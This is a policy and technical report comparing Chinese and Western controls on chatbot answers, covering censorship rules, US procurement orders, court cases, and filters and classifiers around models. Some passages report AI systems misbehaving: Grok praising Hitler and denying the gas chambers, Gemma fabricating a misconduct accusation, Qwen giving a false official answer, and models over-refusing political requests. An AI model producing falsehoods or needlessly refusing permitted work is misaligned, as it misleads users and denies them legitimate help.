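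The published cases concern sex, fraud and children more than politics. In June 2025, Shanghai officials summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with invented characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content. In the 2026 campaign, the CAC found pornographic material in the profiles and conversations of AI characters on several other sites. It listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for operators that refused to fix such problems.

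China has since expanded the law behind these actions. The revised Cybersecurity Law of 28 October 2025 has a separate article on AI that supports its development but also stresses ethics, risk monitoring and assessment. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree, records that interim measures on human-like interactive services, which include companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. One such service completed the national filing during September and October.

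### What happens to users

The Hangzhou company must screen what its users type and publish a rule for suspending those who enter forbidden material too many times in a row or in one day. The standard leaves both limits to the company. It also requires the company to have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

When a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities, Article 14 of the Measures requires it to act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Article 11 forbids providers from illegally passing on users' records, but this does not prevent reports that the law requires. The Measures do not specify when asking a forbidden question becomes an illegal activity, so a cautious company may report more than it needs to.

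The Measures contain no real-name rule, but other Chinese internet laws have long required many online services to verify their users' identities, often through a phone number. If an account is linked to an identity in this way, officials can use a report about the account to identify the user.

The checks also apply to models that run offline. If a model runs on a phone, the standard requires software on the phone that reviews the model's answers against a keyword list and keeps safety logs. The phone must be able to upload the logs when it reconnects, or let someone export them.

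Most penalties that regulators publicise are for what people post. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) describes a campaign in which authorities penalised 13,421 accounts over AI-generated material, much of it fabricated or unlabelled. The cases in Xinhua's report include fake disaster footage and celebrities' faces in vulgar videos, but also AI parodies of the classic novel *Journey to the West*. Officials objected that the parodies overturned the personalities of important characters. These figures don't show how many people lost access to a chatbot because of what they asked it.

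### Uneven enforcement

The 2025 figures suggest that enforcement depends heavily on location. If the national totals include Shanghai's, the city accounted for about 85% of the content removed and over three-quarters of the AI products, partly because its regulator oversees large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili. The national and Shanghai figures may be based on different counting methods, so the exact shares may not be reliable.

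Filing gives officials an incomplete view. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 registry records and found that they list model families, not individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, share an entry. The standard requires a new safety assessment after an important update, but Bit Wise found little in the draft about which updates count as important. A developer could therefore change a model considerably without changing its filing.

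Companies may also deceive the regulator. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing cited by Bit Wise, argued that developers can train on forbidden data and hide that they did. This is one person's claim, but the checks on training data rely largely on the developer's own records, and several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data were hard to enforce. CSET also doubts that the standard's stricter requirements can be enforced while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Officials can test a chatbot's answers themselves, so those are much harder to hide.

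China has dropped some rules before anyone could see how strictly it would apply them. The February 2024 technical document barred companies from building public services on another company's unfiled model. Geopolitechs warned that this would hurt Chinese start-ups that relied on Llama 2, an American model with public weights. The draft standard that followed three months later left the clause out.

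### The official case

Chinese officials present the system as a way to develop AI while controlling its harms. In Article 3 of the Measures, they give equal weight to development and security and promise "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, violations of children's rights, the distortion of classic literature and low-grade "digital swill" among the targets of the CAC's 2026 campaign.

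The growth in use gives the official case some support. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reports an official estimate of more than 700 million users in June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier. The rules have clearly not stopped Chinese people from using AI, but the figures don't show how many would use it, or what they would ask, under lighter rules.

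Most Western regulators also aim to protect children and stop fraud. These aims justify action against a pornographic companion app or a faked disaster video much better than they justify a keyword list that requires 200 entries for subversion and none for breaches of privacy.

Alibaba accepted the system's political limits but asked for a different way of enforcing them. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, the company urged regulators to loosen controls on training data as long as developers respected national security, personal information and trade secrets. It suggested managing the remaining risks mainly by restricting models' output.

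## What are Western developers forced to do, and what do they choose?

Western law forces AI developers to keep some content out of their models' answers, above all sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, but it leaves most political answers to the companies. Governments can influence those answers in other ways, and developers also restrict a great deal that no official has asked them to.

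These restrictions differ in how far a government compels them. A binding law applies to every company within its scope and penalizes those that break it. A condition on a government contract applies only to companies that want to sell to that government. An official who uses informal pressure, or jawboning, issues no binding order but may hint that one could follow. Companies freely choose all other restrictions. The degree of compulsion can change over time. For example, OpenAI barred sexual content from its image generator in 2022, three years before Congress made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes.

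### Laws on sexual images

US federal law bans child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. An online service that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but federal law does not require the service to search for it. OpenAI chooses to search and must then report what it finds.

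The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether a camera or an AI model produced them. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These duties fall mainly on whoever publishes or hosts the image, and less on a company that only supplies the image model.

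The European Union goes further and regulates the AI systems themselves. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to its AI Act adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. In January 2026, British and EU regulators opened investigations after people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress real people in photographs. The new bans could cover a sexual deepfake made to humiliate a politician, but they don't restrict political criticism of her.

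### European rules for platforms and AI

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to services that carry other people's content. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't fit a stand-alone chatbot well, because the chatbot writes its own answers, but it fits a chatbot inside a large search engine much better. In May 2024, the European Commission threatened to fine Microsoft unless it handed over information about Copilot in its search engine Bing, including information on the risk that false answers would mislead voters. The Commission asked how Microsoft managed the risk, but did not tell it what Copilot should say about any party.

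The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they train them, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks of very large harm. It does not list forbidden political opinions. It classes a system *intended* to influence how people vote as high-risk, and the system's provider will have to assess it against the Act's rules before selling it, though the provider may do the assessment itself. This class does not include a general chatbot that only answers questions about an election.

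Britain's Online Safety Act covers illegal content and content harmful to children, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites. The Act largely doesn't cover a chatbot that talks privately to one person and neither searches the web nor produces pornography. In February 2026 the government said that it would close this gap for illegal content. Even then, the Act would cover a political answer only if it amounted to a crime, such as stirring up racial hatred.

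### Speech crimes

National criminal laws come closest to dictating an answer on a political or historical subject. Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust publicly in a way that could disturb the public peace. The law is difficult to apply to a chatbot, because a private conversation may not count as public and a prosecutor would need to identify a person who acted intentionally. Those difficulties shrink when a chatbot posts in public. France also bans Holocaust denial, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors began examining posts on X in which Grok had claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection.

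These laws restrict what people may say about history, and the United States has no equivalent. But they protect a documented fact and the victims' descendants, and a German user is still free to ask for the harshest possible attack on the German government.

| Law | Does it reach political answers? | Does a general chatbot need approval before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| US laws on child abuse material and intimate images | No | No |
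| EU Digital Services Act | Indirectly, through large platforms' duty to reduce risks to elections | No |
| EU AI Act | Barely, except for systems intended to sway voters | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Only if the answer is illegal or, for children, harmful | No |
| German and French bans on Holocaust denial | Yes, for a narrow set of historical claims | No |

None of these laws requires an equivalent of the Chinese filing. The nearest American case arose from officials' concern that two models' safeguards could fail, not from politics. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the government used export controls in June 2026 to restrict the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with the company.

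### The US order on "woke AI"

The American government has set rules for models' political answers, but only for the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

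The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the second condition by disclosing its evaluations, its specifications or its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). This exception is large enough that a company could, in principle, sell the government an openly slanted model.

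The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the office's director, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints about biased output. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests that use paired political questions. It may ask what the vendor changed to satisfy a foreign government, which would matter for a product built on a Chinese model.

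The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and agencies don't have to apply the rules to free open-source models. It expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

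### How agencies enforce the order

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause under which a model's answers may not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The vendor must test for ideological and demographic bias and give advance notice of changes to its safety policies that could affect neutrality. If the department finds a serious breach, it sets a deadline for correcting it. A vendor that misses the deadline may lose payment, receive a bad mark on its record or lose the contract. Under the executive order, it would also pay the cost of removing the model.

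The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with a memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies three contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, moved in the other direction with a first draft in March 2026 that would have overridden vendors' own safety rules. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) quotes its requirement that a system "must not refuse" to produce output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Taken literally, this would have required developers to undo much of their harmlessness training, at least for government users. Unlike Chinese regulators, who penalise models for refusing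 too little, the GSA would have penalised any refusal based on the vendor's own judgment.

GSA replaced the draft in June. The new version required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and banned bias in training data and system prompts, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause, in effect since 19 October, drops most of that. A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA also capped the removal costs it can charge a vendor at 25% of the order.

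Nobody has defined "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could label whatever they dislike "ideological" and then refuse to work with the vendor. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, welcomed the softer wording but noted that GSA cannot go further while the executive order stands.

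### The US order and Article 4

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures is the obvious comparison because it also specifies which values a model should respect. The table covers it paragraph by paragraph.

| Article 4 | US procurement rules | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold core socialist values; no incitement to subversion or separatism, no harm to the national image, no false and harmful information | Ideological neutrality; no slant towards "dogmas such as DEI" | China prescribes a set of values. The US order prescribes neutrality, but names only one ideology to avoid |
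| Prevent discrimination in design, training data and service | The order counts some anti-bias measures as DEI; the Energy Department still requires tests for demographic bias | Partly opposed |
| Respect intellectual property and business ethics; no unfair competition | No counterpart among the two principles | China only |
| Respect other people's health, reputation, privacy and other rights | No counterpart among the two principles | China only |
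| Improve transparency, accuracy and reliability | Truth-seeking, with documents for the buyer | The closest match |

The two rules are most alike where officials define the distortion that a developer must remove. The US order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI in AI. A sociologist might regard either one as a finding, so a model that reports it could satisfy "truth-seeking" but violate "neutrality". Both governments also ask how a model works internally, including its training and filters, and both can test it with questions the developer doesn't know.

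The order may also affect users outside government. Training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer may prefer to adjust the model that everybody uses. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's analysis, calls the memo the government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer. Trump encouraged this wider effect at the signing, where he urged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

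However, an American developer can ignore the order and still sell its chatbot to every private customer in the country, while a Chinese developer without a filing cannot open a general chatbot to the Chinese public. A federal employee may ask a compliant model for a partisan speech, but Article 4 of China's rules applies whatever the user requests. The government's opponents can also use the order's stated default, since a model that praised the president unprompted would break the Energy Department's clause as clearly as one that insulted him. Companies and advocacy groups publicly attacked GSA's drafts and got much of the wording removed.

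Because of these differences, it is legally inaccurate to call the order an American Article 4. Both still let the government decide what counts as ideology, and how much that matters depends on enforcement. Most of the contract clauses date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether officials will apply them to slant in both directions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government can put heavy pressure on a developer through a contract, as it did with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms forbade using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic publicly refused. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

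Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes and got opposite rulings. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but objected to the broader punishment.

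In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Relying on the timing, the majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted within days of the refusal.

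The majority also counted Claude's training against Anthropic. The company builds restrictions into the model itself, and on several occasions these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal at a critical moment. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson replied that Congress wrote the law against saboteurs, not against an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. She warned that under the ruling a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

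Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The dispute concerns weapons and surveillance, so it offers little evidence about political answers. But Henderson's warning would apply equally to a contractor that refused a demand about its model's answers.

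### Inquiries by American politicians

Officials can also press companies that have no government contract to lose. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to ask whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor AI. Congress can legitimately investigate this, but companies also learn from such a letter which kinds of restriction will bring them trouble.

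Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, was more direct in July 2025, when he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta demanding documents because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might break the state's consumer protection law. Ranking presidents is a matter of opinion, and Bailey was threatening a fraud investigation to challenge an opinion he thought wrong.

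In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google because its model Gemma had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from a website where anyone could try it, explaining that it had meant the model for developers. The accusation was damaging and Blackburn's complaint was justified, but an ordinary person with the same complaint would probably have waited longer for an answer.

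### Demands from India and Turkey

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a user that some experts had called the policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, fascist. A minister publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March, the IT ministry issued an advisory that told companies to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after the industry protested. India, a democracy, had briefly asked for something close to the approval China requires before launch, through an advisory of doubtful legal force. Meanwhile, Google restricted Gemini's answers about the Indian election, as it did for elections elsewhere.

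In July 2025, after Grok had insulted President Erdoğan in replies on X, an Ankara court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts. The order was legally binding in Turkey. Musk's companies had to choose whether to obey it, contest it or leave the country, a choice Western platforms have faced over censorship orders for 20 years.

A platform can hide a post in one country and show it everywhere else, but restrictions that developers train into a model are harder to confine. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, used an internet address in Australia to ask ten commercial models for flyers and poems attacking governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about countries that don't. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which does not bind a user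 in Australia.

The Board could not establish the cause. The models may have picked up caution from their training data without any official asking for it, and their explanations for refusing are unreliable. The Board therefore wants AI companies to disclose every government request that affects a model's output, including requests made during training. Social media companies already publish counts of official removal requests, but a similar count would miss demands that change a model's training, because no post is removed.

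### What the US Constitution forbids

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies, so a user has no constitutional complaint when a developer freely chooses to keep its chatbot from discussing a subject. The developer may have one if a government official forces it to do so.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of views. A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would conflict with that reasoning if a model's answers count as its developer's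 expression.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing speech for them. Bailey's letter looks vulnerable under this test because he had the power to sue and he objected to an opinion.

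*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made such cases harder for users to bring. Two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not link their own injuries to particular officials, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. A chatbot user would find that link even harder to prove, because she would have to show that pressure from a particular official, rather than the training data or the company's own caution, caused the chatbot to refuse her request.

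Contracts are a separate case because the government may generally decide what it buys. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court stopped it from using funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded work. Vague conditions are also risky. National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’* (2026) describes an October 2026 ruling on a different order, which covers contractors' own DEI programmes. The judge let that order stand because it defined the banned activities as intentional discrimination. He said it might well have violated the First Amendment without that definition. The "woke AI" order gives examples of DEI but never defines "ideological dogmas". The analogy is limited, since the case concerned how contractors treat people, while the AI order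 sets specifications for a product.

### Is a model's answer speech?

All these protections are weaker if a chatbot's answers are not legally speech, and American courts have not settled whether they are. A developer can argue that it exercises editorial judgment over the answers by writing principles and training the model on them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude fits that description well. The counterargument is that no human chooses or even foresees a particular answer. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that hands its moderation to an AI tool is still expressing anything itself.

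In May 2025, a Florida judge considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother had sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. The D.C. Circuit didn't need to resolve it when it rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, because the protected speech in that case was the company's public advocacy.

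The users' right may be the firmer basis because it does not depend on whether anyone is speaking through the model, or who. A government order to suppress answers about the government would harm users either way.

### What companies choose for themselves

Most refusals that Western users encounter are not required by law. Developers worry about lawsuits and bad press, and their business customers don't want a customer service bot that insults people. In February 2024, Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founders because of a setting Google had chosen to avoid a different kind of embarrassment. Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people to protect its reputation, without an order from any regulator.

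Developers choose these rules, so the rules vary. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the instruction. No American law required xAI to add the instruction or to remove it. A user who finds one chatbot too restrictive or too offensive can switch to another, unless its developer has made the same choice for commercial reasons.

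Some choices are less free than they look, since a company that loosens its rules after an election may be trying to please the new government.

### Bans and reports to the police

A Western user who breaks a developer's rules usually gets a refusal, then perhaps a warning, and in serious or repeated cases loses the account. The company decides this under its terms of service. A banned user can go to a competitor or run an open model at home, so the penalty is lighter than a state penalty would be. It can still be severe when a person relies on one account for many things. In 2021, Google closed the account of a San Francisco father whose phone had uploaded a photograph of his toddler's infection, taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

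Apart from the duty to report child abuse material, American developers largely decide for themselves when to call the police. US privacy law allows but does not require communications providers to hand over messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that human reviewers would examine conversations in which users appeared to plan harm to others, and might alert the police if the threat was imminent. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

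In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over conversations about violence but did not tell the police because it decided that the conversations showed no imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Under pressure from Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police. A lower threshold for referral may prevent some attacks, but it will also lead OpenAI to report more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

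A Chinese provider's duty to report users can extend to political speech, whereas OpenAI's criteria for reporting them concern violence. An American who asks ChatGPT for a leaflet demanding the president's resignation has broken no law, and OpenAI has no duty to report the request.

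## Do the two use the same techniques?

The two use largely the same techniques. Whether developers want a chatbot to avoid calls to overthrow the government or instructions for making nerve gas, they can filter the training data, show the model example answers, reward the answers they prefer and put filters around the finished service. The two approaches differ more in which content they target and in whether the model openly refuses or gives an approved answer instead.

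### From a written rule to a refusal

The Chinese standard's item on inciting people to subvert state power and OpenAI's ban on help with chemical weapons are both lines of text. Neither affects a model until a developer turns it into training data or software.

Developers can start by removing text from the training data. The Chinese standard's screening rules would keep out a site full of essays against one-party rule. American developers have no such rules, but some filter out weapons material anyway. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had removed hazardous biological information from the training data of its open-weight model GPT-OSS. The same month, Anthropic reported an experiment in which filtering cut a model's performance on questions about weapons by about a third, with little loss elsewhere.

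Censored text can also shape a model whose developer never wrote a political rule. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked popular models the same questions in the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described their farming, music and festivals and briefly mentioned "tense relations" with Han people. In traditional characters, it described camps and accused the Chinese government of genocide. The researchers also searched Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers train on, for 326 sites that follow Chinese information controls, and found content from 325. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the link between censored text and ChatGPT's answers is an inference. Some of the difference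 may also reflect what people in Taiwan and Hong Kong believe, as well as mainland censorship.

The developer then trains the model on sample conversations in which it refuses a request, such as one for a leaflet urging people to topple the government or, in the weapons version, one for a nerve gas recipe. Both developers also need samples of questions the model should answer, such as how the National People's Congress works or how doctors treat nerve gas poisoning. Without them, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions the congress or the gas.

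Nobody can write a sample answer for every request, so the developer then has the chatbot produce pairs of answers, and a judge picks the better one in each pair. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than the other, the probability that the judge prefers it is usually modeled as 1/(1 + e^−d), so a two-point lead means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

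In constitution-based training, a language model judges answers using a written principle, which might be "choose the answer that gives less help to someone making a chemical weapon." A Chinese developer could replace this with "choose the answer less likely to incite subversion" without changing the rest of the procedure. Chinese developers publish little about how they judge political answers, so it is unclear how many use this method.

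Input and output filters come last and work while the service is running. An output filter often checks the answer while the model is still writing it. If the filter is a classifier, it estimates how likely a text is to break the rule, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more forbidden text, but also more permitted text.

### Filters in five Chinese chatbots

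The best evidence on how Chinese companies combine these tools comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions, and asked each question five times in each of English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese between 9 and 16 March 2025. They compared what each company's server sent with what the user saw to tell whether and when a filter had intervened.

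The table counts the questions that each service blocked at least once. It leaves out refusals by the models themselves.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Where most blocks happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
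| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao either blocked a question all five times it was asked or never did. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded reference to 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

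Three services also blocked responses at the search stage. The researchers had switched on web search, which lets a chatbot look for sources before it answers. Kimi stopped 121 times after finding sources but before writing anything, and DeepSeek sometimes did the same. Baidu-Chat could stop before or after the search results arrived.

The output filters were far less predictable. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its own answer to a question, only 29 recurred in all five attempts. A model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain whatever triggers the filter. Sometimes the user saw part of the answer before an error message replaced it. DeepSeek repeatedly blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because a correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping. No rule in the Chinese standard forbids naming the president, so the blocking looks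 like the result of a crude filter rather than a deliberate policy.

The models' own training also restricted their answers. Ablove and colleagues counted 57 short refusals written by the models themselves, 36 of them by DeepSeek's. These were unreliable too. A question that produced such a refusal did so in three out of five attempts on average. Training also produced approved answers. When asked in simplified Chinese why Foreign Minister Qin Gang was dismissed, Qwen once replied that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four attempts, it mentioned his dismissal and reports of an affair.

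The researchers chose questions they expected to trigger filters, so the totals don't show how often an ordinary user encounters one. Ablove and colleagues tested the services from the United States, with smaller checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and concluded that the companies export Chinese censorship to foreign users. Users in mainland China may face stricter filters. All five services have changed since then.

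### Why legal liability favours filters

A Chinese provider is legally responsible, as the producer, for its chatbot's answers. Training reduces the number of forbidden answers but rarely eliminates them, because a model picks its words partly by chance. Suppose a trained model answers one forbidden question in 200, and users ask 100,000 of them in a day. The model would give 500 forbidden answers, any of which could reach a regulator as a screenshot. An output filter that catches 95% of those would leave 25.

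Filters also suit the way regulators work. A company can add a new keyword within minutes of an official's call, whereas retraining a model takes much longer and may change its answers on other subjects. An inspector can also read the keyword list. Ablove and colleagues argue that alignment alone can't satisfy strictly enforced rules, partly because the training data is too large to clean completely and a model can invent forbidden content in reply to a harmless question. This explanation fits what they measured, but they inferred it rather than hearing it from the companies.

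A company has more to lose from blocking too little than from blocking too much. It may face a penalty if its filter lets through a call for revolution, whereas blocking a schoolchild's question about the president only annoys the child. The standard's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions gives companies a reason to block less, as does competition from chatbots that answer more.

Liability can't explain everything, because all five companies operate under the same law, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. Chinese blog hosts varied in much the same way when MacKinnon tested them in 2009.

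### Filters around Western models

Western developers use filters at the same two points, and they have built the most elaborate ones to block help with weapons. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a pair of classifiers, one for the input and one for the output. They started with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate thousands of examples from it, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with such classifiers to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

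When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it used two stages to screen for dangerous biology content. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology, and if it did, a slower reasoning model judged whether the content was dangerous. A student's question about photosynthesis would go to the second stage and should pass it. A keyword list that blocks a president's name has no second stage to judge whether the content is harmful.

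The reason for these filters is similar to the Chinese one. Trained refusals sometimes fail, and the developer thinks even one failure could have very serious consequences. A Chinese company mainly fears being penalized itself. With biological weapons the fear is mass death, although American developers also worry about lawsuits and their reputations. In both countries, the extra protection wrongly blocks some questions and uses more computing time. Anthropic reported that its 2025 classifiers raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by almost 24%.

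Besides material about weapons, Western services filter sexual images of children, and Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024. The study of Chinese chatbots tested no Western service, so it can't show which side's filters make more mistakes.

### The same recognition, different responses

Frank (2026), in the preprint *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined what happens inside models when users ask about subjects sensitive in China. The paper had not been peer reviewed. He tested nine models with public weights from five developers. Eight were Chinese, and the ninth was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

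He first trained a probe for each model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt. His probes perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls, but they also perfectly separated food prompts from technology prompts, and even two groups of prompts that he had labelled at random. Each prompt produces thousands of internal numbers, so with only 48 prompts a probe can always find some pattern that divides them, and the perfect score on the political prompts therefore proves nothing.

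In a harder test, he trained the probe on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tried it on a sixth. In the eight models he reports, the best probes were right 94% to 100% of the time. He chose the best layer of each model after seeing the results, which inflates these scores a little. Still, the models seem to represent something general about political sensitivity in China. The probe for Microsoft's model scored 99%, about as well as those for the Chinese models.

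The models' answers had much less in common. In a human review of 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave party propaganda in 94% and a DeepSeek model in 78%. GLM-4-9B, also Chinese, gave accurate answers in 88%. Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59%. Frank concludes that models easily recognise a subject, and that later training determines how they respond to it, a step he calls "routing".

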